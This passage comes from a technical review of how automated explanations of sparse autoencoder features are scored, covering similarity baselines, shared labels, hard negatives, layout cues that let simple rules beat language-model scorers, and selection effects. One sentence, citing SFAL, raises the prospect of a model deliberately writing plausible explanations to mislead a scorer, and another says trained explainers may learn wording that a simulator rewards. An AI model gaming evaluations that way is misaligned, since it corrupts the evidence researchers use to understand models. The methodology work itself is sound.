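Now suppose the explainer starts every explanation with the same long phrase, and this moves each similarity halfway to 1. The matched average rises to 0.90, so the dictionaries seem more alike. The baseline rises to 0.75, so the difference falls to 0.15, and by that measure they seem less alike. Neither is true, since the features haven't changed. Dividing by the room left above the baseline solves the problem in this case. With $m$ for the matched average and $b$ for the baseline,

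$$\frac{m-b}{1-b}=\frac{0.80-0.50}{1-0.50}=\frac{0.90-0.75}{1-0.75}=0.6.$$

The ratio stays the same if a shared phrase moves all similarities the same fraction of the way to 1. Real phrases won't do this exactly, but the ratio should still be steadier than the raw average or the difference. The baseline also takes little compute for large dictionaries. If the embeddings have length 1, the average similarity over all possible pairs is the dot product of the two dictionaries' mean embeddings, and the matched pairs are too few to affect it.

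A baseline of randomly shuffled pairs doesn't detect explanations that are too vague to identify more than a topic. Suppose the explainer calls every programming feature "code syntax". Any two programming features then have a similarity of 1, even if the algorithm has paired them wrongly, but the baseline stays low because most shuffled pairs combine a programming feature with an unrelated one. A stricter baseline would compare each explanation with those of its partner's nearest neighbours in the dictionary. If matched pairs average 0.95, shuffled pairs 0.50 and these neighbours 0.93, the comparison with shuffled pairs suggests a close match between features, but the small difference from the neighbours shows that the explanations agree on little more than the topic.

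Different wording can thus change the result even when the features stay the same. If researchers tell an explainer to be brief and general, dictionaries will tend to look more alike in a matched comparison, features will tend to look more like single concepts under Kopf and colleagues' score, and Distant Text Similarity will tend to get worse. Asking for specific, distinctive wording has the opposite effects. Comparisons are safer when researchers use the same explainer, instructions and embedding model for every dictionary, and when they also test the explanations against activations, as Kopf and colleagues did.

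## Testing whether an explanation picks out its own feature

An explanation can describe a feature's activating texts correctly and still fit many other features just as well. The usual tests seldom reveal this, because the scorer only has to tell activating texts from random ones.

### Why random texts are easy to rule out

If $k$ of a dictionary's $m$ features are active on a typical token, the average feature is active on a fraction $k/m$ of all tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a public OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2 with 131,072 features, 32 of which are active on each token. Its average feature is active on 0.024% of tokens and has a less than 1% chance of being active anywhere in a random text of 32 tokens.

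Random texts rarely have anything to do with the feature, so an explanation that gives only the general topic is enough to rule them out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. The explanation "Greek philosophers and Californian cities" would score very well against random texts, although it wrongly includes Plato and San Diego.

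Real explanations can have the same fault. He et al. describe a feature that Neuronpedia explained as web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature at all. Their own explainer identified the programming language Dart, and texts written from its explanation activated the feature strongly. "Web development" would probably have done well in an ordinary detection test too, because few random texts are about programming.

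Non-activating texts chosen for their resemblance to the activating ones, called hard negatives, make the test harder. In the earlier example of an embedding score, the activating texts had similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41 to the explanation, the random texts had 0.50, 0.38 and 0.30, and the AUROC was 8/9, or 0.89. Suppose we replace the random texts with three on the same topic as the activating ones, with similarities of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.45. The first activating text ranks above all three, the second above only the last, and the third above none. The AUROC falls to 4/9, or 0.44, although the feature and the explanation haven't changed.

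### One label for 101 features

Many features can end up with the same explanation if explanations only need to be specific enough to rule out random texts. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and counts how often it happens in a public collection of labels from the Sparse Feature Circuits project. Researchers on that project wrote the labels by hand for features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M.

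The 722 features that McCann analyses have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. The average label covers 3.07 features, but that figure understates how widely features share labels, because more than half of the labels apply to only one feature each. McCann's counts imply that the average feature shares its label with at least 20 others.

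McCann also measures how much a label helps to identify its feature. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the feature. The average shortfall is

$$H=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

If four of eight features share the label "plural nouns" and the other four each have their own label, identifying a feature takes 3 bits, and the labels fall short by an average of 4/8 × 2 = 1 bit. For the 722 features, identification takes 9.50 bits and the average shortfall is 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 70% of the information. This shortfall is like having to guess among about seven features.

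These figures probably don't apply to a typical dictionary. Among other things, the project studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, so many of its features concern grammatical number. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 contain the word "singular" or "plural", and the other two are "she" and "he". Randomly chosen features would have more varied labels.

The features also come from many dictionaries, because each SAE covers one component of one layer. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 dictionaries, an average of between five and six each. If several layers represent the fact that a noun is plural, the same label may be right for all of them. Repeated labels within a single dictionary are harder to justify, but they also occur. All ten "she" features come from one dictionary, as do all nine "he" features.

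In some cases, the people who wrote the labels knew more than they included in them. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts, several languages, and features that predict the words "are" or "were". For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". The writers could therefore have given at least some of these features more specific labels.

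McCann expects collisions to be even more common among machine-written explanations, but hasn't measured them. Collisions with identical wording seem likely to be less common. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two standard explainers describe the same feature five times, from different samples of its activating texts. The descriptions were identical 12.2% of the time for one explainer and 0.0% for the other. An explainer that rarely repeats itself on one feature will rarely give two features exactly the same sentence. It may still give them explanations with the same meaning, which a count of identical strings would miss.

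### Why a detection score cannot show that an explanation is distinctive

McCann proves a proposition about detection scores. Suppose that two features $f$ and $g$ have the same explanation, $E(f)=E(g)$, and are active on exactly the same texts in the test set $T$. If the score $S$ depends only on the explanation and on which texts activate the feature, then

$$S\big(f,E(f),T\big)=S\big(g,E(g),T\big).$$

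The scorer receives the same explanation and texts for both features, so it makes the same predictions. The correct answers are also the same, so any formula that compares predictions with correct answers gives both features the same score.

Taken literally, the proposition covers a harmless case. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, nothing about those texts can distinguish them, so we shouldn't expect an explanation to do so. The premise matters more than the conclusion, because a detection score depends only on the explanation and the activations of one feature. An explanation could get a perfect score for $f$ and be equally true of a hundred other features, so a high score can't show that the explanation singles $f$ out.

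When the features do differ, a detection score sometimes reveals that an explanation is too vague, but this depends on the test texts. Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology. Most random texts contain a plural noun, so a scorer given the explanation "plural nouns" would wrongly accept most of them, and both features would score badly. Now suppose $f$ is active on algebra and $g$ on geometry, and both have the explanation "mathematics". Random texts are seldom about mathematics, so both features would score well. So random texts can reveal vague explanations of common things but not of rare ones, and most features in a large dictionary respond to rare things.

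### Scoring against the nearest features

McCann's main remedy is a discrimination score, which tests an explanation on texts that activate similar features. Let $D(f)$ be the $k$ features whose activations overlap most with those of $f$, by Jaccard similarity. For each feature $g$ in this set, the procedure draws pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. If $J(t,E(f))$ is the probability that the scorer gives to text $t$ activating the feature, then

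$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\big].$$

With the explanation "plural nouns", a scorer could only guess which of two texts came from the algebra feature and which from the biology feature, so the score should be about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a scorer that rated both texts equally would get 0. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, would raise that to 0.5.

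McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, which means 64 judgements per feature. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score, but the estimate seems to treat a single judgement as a whole detection score. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature for detection, so a discrimination score need not take more computation, apart from finding the neighbours.

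The score is undefined when $g$ is active only on texts that also activate $f$, because no text then activates $g$ alone. This happens when $f$ covers a concept and $g$ covers part of it, and an explanation is especially likely to confuse two such features.

A remedy that takes less computation is to divide the detection score by the number of features that have the same explanation. For one of the 101 "plural nouns" features, a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This adjustment depends far too much on wording. If an explainer wrote "nouns in the plural" for one of those features, that feature would keep its 0.95, although the new explanation is no more specific. McCann hasn't tried either remedy on machine-written explanations.

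### Finding hard negatives

In 2024, EleutherAI tried detection with hard negatives. For each feature, it found the ten features with the most similar decoder directions and used their ten most strongly activating texts as the non-activating texts. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, and rose again when the texts came from less similar features.

However, similar features are often active on the same texts, and EleutherAI didn't remove texts that also activated the feature under test. If the explanation and the scorer are both perfect but half of the supposed negatives activate the feature, the scorer marks that half as positive, which counts as an error, and balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A perfect explanation would score 0.5 only if all the negatives activated the feature. Mislabelled texts therefore probably account for some of the fall, and vague explanations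 for much of the rest. McCann's discrimination score avoids the problem because its negatives never activate the feature under test.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negatives by text similarity instead of feature similarity. They look for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If an explanation also fits these sentences, it is too broad. They report that, on this test, explanations from existing methods tend to be too broad and to ignore second meanings.

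The two ways of choosing negatives reveal different mistakes. For the invented feature that responds to "stop" after "don't", the sentences most similar to "Please don't stop now" might be about carrying on, without the word "stop". These would show that "talk of carrying on without a break" is a poor explanation, but not that "the word *stop*" is too broad. Showing that requires a sentence that uses "stop" differently, such as one about a bus stop. If the dictionary has a feature with a similar decoder direction for other uses of "stop", its activating texts would provide one.

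Ma and colleagues also changed the explainer so that it builds explanations from separate components instead of free-form text, and refines them step by step in a tree, where one draft can lead to several revisions. This structure should make it easier to correct one part of an explanation, such as the condition that "don't" comes first, without rewriting the rest. They found that both the format and the tree improved the explanations. As with any explainer that revises its drafts against a test, the gain is most convincing when the final score uses different negatives from the ones that guided the revisions.

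Researchers can also create hard negatives, which are texts that almost contain a concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that seem to respond to reasoning. They inject tokens into texts and use a language model to find counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a text without any reasoning activates such a feature, the feature is probably responding to a word that often accompanies reasoning. EleutherAI has warned that language models are not very good at writing hard negatives. Running a new text through the model shows whether the text activates the feature, but not whether the text is close enough to the concept to be a hard test.

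People can also write near misses. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that would not. One feature responds to variants of "expected to", and its description included the detail that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about not knowing the meaning of the phrase "expected to", but it strongly activated the feature. The detail was true of most activating texts, but the feature also activates on texts where the phrase doesn't indicate anticipation.

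An explanation can score low against hard negatives because the feature is inactive on some texts that fit the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines how often a feature is active on newly written texts that resemble its activating ones. The earlier feature for words that start with S was inactive on 5% of these new texts. If its hard negatives come from that 5%, the explanation "words starting with S" will score low, and only a list of exceptions could do better. The low score still correctly measures how well the explanation predicts activations, but asking for a better explanation would not help.

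### When several features should share an explanation

A shared explanation may be correct if several features represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang point out that if a dictionary has more features than there are concepts to represent, the extra features must either stay inactive or duplicate other features' concepts. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. The two Arabic features that Bricken and colleagues found may be an example, since one is active on some instances of "al-" that the other misses. If both had the explanation "Arabic script", neither explanation would be wrong.

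Boggust and colleagues treat identical explanations of similar features as a goal. Their explainer uses a small formal language, with separate notations for an exact word, a word in all its forms and a category of words. Two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B respond to the token "Advertisement". Ordinary explanations described one as "the word Advertisement" and the other as "advertisement markers", while the formal explanations were identical. Repeated attempts to explain the same feature produced identical formal explanations 33.6% of the time, and the formal explanations scored about as well as ordinary ones on accuracy. McCann's adjustment would penalise the formal explanations for their consistency, even though consistency makes duplicate features easier to find.

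Duplicate features may still be a fault of the dictionary. Zhang and Wang call features redundant if their decoder directions are nearly identical. In hundreds of SAEs, they found that the features that contribute most to the total activation tend to be more redundant and harder to interpret than others. The ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. An average over features gives little weight to these few, so it may understate how often someone using the dictionary encounters duplicates.

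Splitting also affects comparisons between small and large dictionaries. Random texts may favour large dictionaries, as with SAEBench, but hard negatives from neighbouring features favour small ones, because the neighbours in a large dictionary are closer. Choosing negatives by text similarity doesn't entirely remove this bias, since a feature that covers half of a concept will have close negatives from the other half. A claim that larger dictionaries are more interpretable is more convincing if it holds with both random and hard negatives.

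### Telling splitting from vagueness

Splitting leaves a pattern in the activations that researchers can look for without reading any explanations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, describe an ideal split. A parent feature in one dictionary has activation $z$. In the other dictionary, each input that activates the parent activates exactly one of several children, with the same activation $z$, and all the children have the parent's decoder direction. Let $m$ be the average of $z^2$ over all inputs, and $m_i$ the part of that average from the inputs that child $i$ covers. The co-activation of two features is the average product of their activations, divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. For the parent and child $i$, it is

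$$\rho_i=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

The squares of the children's co-activations with the parent add up to 1. If one child covers 64% of $m$ and the other covers 36%, their co-activations are the square roots, 0.8 and 0.6. A third feature with the same explanation but a co-activation of 0.1 with the parent would account for only 1% of $m$, so the split wouldn't explain why that feature shares the explanation.

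The children are never active together, although their decoder directions are identical. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. McCann's discrimination score chooses neighbours by overlapping activations, so in an ideal split it would not choose one child as a neighbour of another. EleutherAI's method would.

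To test for splitting, researchers could train a smaller dictionary on the same activations and look for a parent whose squared co-activations with the features add up to nearly 1 and whose decoder direction is similar to theirs. The decoder condition is necessary because activations alone can be misleading. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that looking for features that are active only when a supposed parent is active often pairs unrelated concepts. A feature active on nearly every token would pass as the parent of almost everything. Real splits won't fit the ideal exactly, so researchers would also need to compare the results with those for random groups of features.

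Even if two features have a common parent, their shared explanation may be too vague. For example, if a "plural nouns" feature splits into one feature for algebra and another for biology, the shared explanation is right for the parent but too vague for either child. Two further tests would help separate these cases. The first checks whether the shared explanation distinguishes texts that activate either feature from hard negatives that activate neither. In the second, an explainer sees texts that activate only one feature and texts that activate only the other, and describes the difference. A scorer then uses that description to sort new texts.

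| Shared explanation rules out hard negatives | New description tells the two features apart | Likely reason for the shared explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One concept, split in a way that is hard to describe |
| Yes | Yes | One concept, split into parts that need more specific explanations |
| No | Yes | A vague explanation of two different features |
| No | No | A poor explanation, or features without a clear pattern |

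The notes on algebra and science suggest that at least some of the "plural nouns" features belong in the second row. A "no" in the second column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the explainer may have missed a real difference. Intruder detection could check this without an explanation. If people shown four texts from one feature and one from the other can find the odd one out more often than chance (20%), the explainer missed a real difference.

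## High scores obtained without reading the explanation

Vague explanations can score well when the test texts are too easy to tell apart. A scorer could do well even without an explanation if the way researchers cut, mark or order the texts gives away the answers. Chen measured this with rules that answer the test questions using only the layout of a text, not its words or the explanation. If such a rule does as well as a language model, the model's score alone is no evidence that the explanation is good.

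### Marks that give away the answer

The website Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 test runs for 500 random features from one SAE for GPT-2 small. The scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one run. The texts are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cuts the activating ones around the token where the feature is most active. In 91.3% of the activating texts, this was the ninth token, the exact centre. This token is nearly always marked, because fuzzing marks the tokens that activate the feature. In non-activating texts, the software chooses which tokens to mark using a random number generator that restarts from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in text after text, and almost never on the centre.

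Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy is 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. It beat Gemini on 312 runs and lost on 59, and beat Llama on 437 and lost on 23.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in non-activating texts fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. Its average would still be higher than the language models', but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A drop of this size makes sense because non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average, so random placement would mark the centre of about 21% of them, and the rule would wrongly accept those texts.

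The number of marks also reveals the answer, regardless of where the marks are. Activating texts have only 1.9 marks on average, because the software marks a token in them only if its activation is at least 30% of the highest in the text. The software gives every non-activating text for a feature the same number of marks, which is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, including weakly active ones. A rule that answers "no" for texts with that number of marks and "yes" for all others scores 0.969.

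Changes to the software have moved these cues without removing them. On 27 newer Neuronpedia runs for features of Gemma 2 2B, the texts are 127 tokens long and the strongest activation can be anywhere in the text. The centre rule scores 0.552 on these runs, but the counting rule scores 0.981, while the language models score 0.794. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' Delphi software doesn't centre its texts by default. But it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating text, and only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that answers "no" whenever that token is marked scores 0.978. Chen also found that Delphi tests each explanation on 50 texts, 10 of which it has already shown to the explainer. SAEBench shows its test texts without marks, so rules of this kind can't be applied there.

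There is a limit to what any rule can score from the marks alone. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of some property $S$ of the marks, such as their number, in activating and non-activating texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions is half the sum of their differences, and

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}\big),\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_S\big|P_+(S)-P_-(S)\big|.$$

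Suppose 40% of activating texts have one mark, 40% have two and 20% have four, while every non-activating text has four. The differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. Answering "yes" unless a text has four marks reaches this limit, because that rule is right on 80% of activating texts and all non-activating ones.

If the marks had the same distribution in both kinds of text, the distance would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. Researchers could make the distributions match by giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text. Chen derived this fix but hasn't built a test with it.

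### Position and order in simulation

Simulation uses no marks, but centred texts still show where the feature is likely to be active. On the same 500 features, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gives an average simulation score of 0.732. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are at the centre of a text, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ the average activations of central and other tokens, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of all activations. The score of this rule is

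$$r=\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}.$$

If the feature is active only on central tokens, this simplifies to

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the central activations divided by their mean. For texts of 17 tokens, $\pi$ is 1/17 and $1-\pi$ is 0.941. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the score is $\sqrt{0.941/1.191}$, or about 0.89, whatever the explanation says. Neuronpedia's sets also contain non-activating texts, usually 5 out of 25, and these have an activation of 0 at the centre. Adding them to this example raises $\kappa$ to 0.75 and lowers the score to 0.79. Real features are also active away from the centre, which helps explain why the measured average is lower still.

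OpenAI's simulation data has a different cue, the order of the passages. Each neuron's test set combines the passages that activate it most strongly with random ones, and the published files list the five strongest first. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. This rule scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, and did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. But the comparison shows that a scorer could beat GPT-4 by identifying the passages that activate a neuron strongly, without distinguishing between the tokens within them.

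A third formula separates these two skills:

$$r=r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta+r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} .$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted values for individual tokens after subtracting those averages. If a rule predicts the same value for every token in a passage, $\hat\eta$ is 1 and the term with $r_w$ is zero. Its score is then $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$.

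Suppose one passage has two tokens with activations of 0 and 8, and another has two tokens with activations of 0 and 0. The total squared variation is 48, of which 16 lies between the passages, so $\eta$ is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. Predicting 1 for both tokens in the first passage and 0 for both in the second gets this score without identifying the active token. In OpenAI's data, $\eta$ averages 0.288, so someone who knew only the average activation of each passage would score nearly twice as high as GPT-4.

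### Whether the cues changed real scores

The rules show how well a scorer could do by using the cues, but not whether language models used them. To find out, Chen looked for stored fuzzing questions that the centre rule gets wrong. The first 50 features in the dictionary had only 16 such texts for each of three language models. Eleven were activating texts without a mark at the centre, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were non-activating texts with a mark at the centre, and the models rejected them all. A scorer that followed the centre rule would have rejected the eleven and accepted the five, but 16 texts are too few to rule out a slight influence.

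It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the counting rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This may be because they used the number of marks, or because features with sharply defined activations are easier for both the models and the rule.

Researchers could still rank features correctly when scorers use the cues, as long as every feature benefits equally. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, doesn't disclose its architecture or training data, and Chen reports no affiliation with the company or funding from it. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and on new texts without the position cue, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. Its scores on Neuronpedia's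 texts correlated less closely with the centre rule's scores (0.512). The features therefore largely kept their order, but Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the new texts. Some of the fall may have other causes, because the new texts were also longer and a larger share of them were random.

This result is only partly reassuring, because the test could miss a moderate distortion. When Chen tried the same test on invented rankings that mixed true scores with the effect of position, the test detected a problem only when position had a weight of at least 0.6. Researchers also compare average scores between dictionaries, and those averages could differ just because one team centred its texts and another didn't.

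Scorers trained on such data are at greater risk. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on 100 other features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of that score. Its input still included the words of the text, so it may have learned which kinds of word tend to activate features, as well as where in the text activating tokens tend to appear. On the new texts, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

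### A test without the position cue

For the new texts, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web pages. Each feature usually had five windows with an activation at a random position and five windows chosen at random. On these, the centre rule scored 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.015. An earlier attempt had joined four of Neuronpedia's texts, which moved the positional cue without removing it. Predicting an activation at the centre of each piece scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

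The new windows also had to start with the special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's texts without it, their median correlation with the stored values was only 0.082. Adding the token raised the correlation to 0.978. GPT-2 processes the first position differently from the others, and without the special token, a real word takes that position.

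On the repaired test, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each feature had another feature's, the score fell to 0.013. Jev did better with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features, so it was clearly using the explanations. By the formula above, 0.285 of the 0.331 comes from finding the right tokens within a window and only 0.045 from telling the windows apart.

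An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a similar result, which is useful because Jev is a closed product. Llama scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It did less well against a stricter comparison that uses the true activations to find the best position for each feature separately. That comparison scores 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. It is a demanding standard because, with so few windows per feature, some position will fit well by luck.

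Jev also scored higher than GPT-4 on OpenAI's 400 neurons (0.197 against 0.160). But about three quarters of that lead comes from telling passages apart. Jev may also have seen OpenAI's data in training, because it has been public since 2023. Training exposure isn't a concern for the repaired test, because Chen computed its activations for the first time.

### Broad explanations

An explanation can also get an undeservedly high score by being too broad. Recall never falls when an explanation becomes broader, so a test that mostly measures recall can't penalise breadth. The table scores four explanations of Oikarinen and colleagues' pet neuron, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat and three other animals. Intersection over union is the Jaccard similarity between the pictures that fit the explanation and those that activate the neuron.

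| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only intersection over union gives the right answer, "pet", a higher score than the other three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two checks on any measure. They start with the correct labels for a concept, then either remove half of them at random or add extra ones. The score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tested pass both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC and the common practice of testing on a mixture of top and random texts both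 fail.

Suppose a rare feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and its explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong, so its F1 score is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71. Its AUROC and balanced accuracy are both 0.9995, because the 10 mistakes are a tiny share of the 9,990 non-activating texts. A typical detection test with 100 random non-activating texts would probably include none of the mistakes, and every measure would then be perfect. Hard negatives make such mistakes easier to find.

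Leaving out non-activating texts altogether makes the problem worse. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding its activations. It bases its simulation scores on 50 activating texts per feature, so these scores can't show whether an explanation also fits texts that leave the feature inactive. Its detection and fuzzing scores are also higher for transcoders, so its conclusion doesn't depend on simulation alone. Paulo and colleagues point out that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. Researchers concentrate on them because simulating hundreds of texts per feature takes a lot of compute.

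Zhang and Wang ask for explanations of no more than 15 words, to discourage lists of several unrelated meanings. In a check on 2,240 features, raising the limit to 60 words increased accuracy only from 57.3% to 60.2%.

Gao and colleagues propose a measure that penalises explanations that are too broad or too narrow. They replace each feature's activations with the values predicted from its explanation, pass the result through the decoder, and measure how well the language model still predicts text. An explanation that is too broad adds activations that shouldn't be there, and one that is too narrow leaves some out. They tried the measure on GPT-2 with their word-pattern explanations.

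### Training and selecting on the score

Scores are also less trustworthy when researchers use them to choose explanations. Suppose a feature has ten equally good explanations, and a scorer would classify 75% of all texts correctly with any of them. On a test with 14 texts, as in SAEBench, the highest of the ten scores would average about 91% if their errors were independent. With 100 texts, the gain from luck would be only six or seven percentage points. Testing the chosen explanation on new texts would bring its expected score back to 75%. Any method that keeps the best of several drafts needs this second test, including agents that revise explanations after seeing the results, such as the one by Han and colleagues.

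Testing on new texts doesn't solve the problem if an explainer has learned what a particular test rewards. The explainer of He and colleagues, for instance, learns from only the strongest of four activations, so an explanation can win even if it fails on three of the four texts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested trained explainers on 1,550 features that they had not seen in training. Some of their explanations got higher simulation scores than the reference explanations, which averaged 0.43. The trained explainers may have described the features better, or they may have learned wording that the simulator handles well. Human raters or a different kind of scorer could settle this, but comparing the explanations with the references can't, because that assumes the references are correct.

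*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the risk that a model could deliberately write plausible explanations that mislead a scorer. Its results suggest that fuzzing scores can be too high even without that intent. Four experts rated how accurately and completely explanations described the top activating texts. The fuzzing scores were bunched towards the top of the scale, and their correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.47 for Gemma 2 9B features and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B features.

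### Which features enter the average

Researchers can raise a dictionary's average score without improving any explanation by testing mostly features that are easy to explain. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an unusually open account of this choice. Boltz-1 is a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The study first compared stable and unstable features that were frequently active and found no difference in interpretability, because almost none of them were clearly interpretable. It then took 150 features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, so an average over this sample describes only that part of the dictionary.

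The threshold for calling a feature interpretable also matters. The study uses intruder detection, where guessing is right 20% of the time, and requires an accuracy of at least 50%. Its software also records whether a feature meets a looser criterion, which is doing significantly better than guessing. Of the 141 features that passed an initial screen, 61 meet this looser criterion.

Frequently active features can be easy to explain. Gao and colleagues found that the features of one small dictionary were easy to describe with word patterns because many were active on a large share of tokens. Their precision and recall scores depended only on whether a feature was active, which is easy to predict for a feature that is active on nearly every token.

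Zhang and Wang object to giving every feature the same weight in an average. They define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation of all features. If a feature has an activation of 6 and all the others add up to 4, its dominance is 0.6. If one feature has an average dominance of 0.3 and a score of 0.5, and three others each have an average dominance of 0.1 and a score of 0.9, the plain average score is 0.8. Weighting by dominance lowers it to 0.7, which better reflects what someone using the dictionary would encounter.

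Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) divides features into four groups by average dominance and tests 20 from each. The explainer sees the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly, but not the activation values. The scorer then gets the explanation and three other texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks the texts by activation. A feature's score is the share of 20 such rankings that are completely correct. Random guessing would be right one time in six.

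Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and remained after Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they are active. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points depending on which language models served as explainer and scorer. On two other SAEs, chosen because they had a gap, DAME found differences of 11.8 and 9.5 points, while a yes-or-no test on the same features showed almost none.

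To check that the ordering task measures something that yes-or-no tests miss, Zhang and Wang invented 80 features with known rules. Each had a correct explanation and one that swapped the situations causing high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, compared with 67 for predicting activation levels on a scale and at most 22 for the yes-or-no methods. This confirms that DAME is sensitive to the strength of activation. It doesn't show that DAME is better in general, because the two explanations agree on when a feature is active, so a yes-or-no test can barely distinguish them.

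### Reporting the lift over a baseline

Scores are easier to interpret when researchers subtract what a scorer could get without the explanation. Zhang and Wang call this difference the lift. Let $y(z)$ be the correct answer for test item $z$, $p_e(z)$ the prediction from explanation $e$, and $p_0(z)$ the prediction of an uninformative baseline. If $s$ scores a prediction against the correct answer, the lift is the difference between two averages over all test items:

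$$P(e)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z),y(z))\big]-\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),y(z))\big].$$

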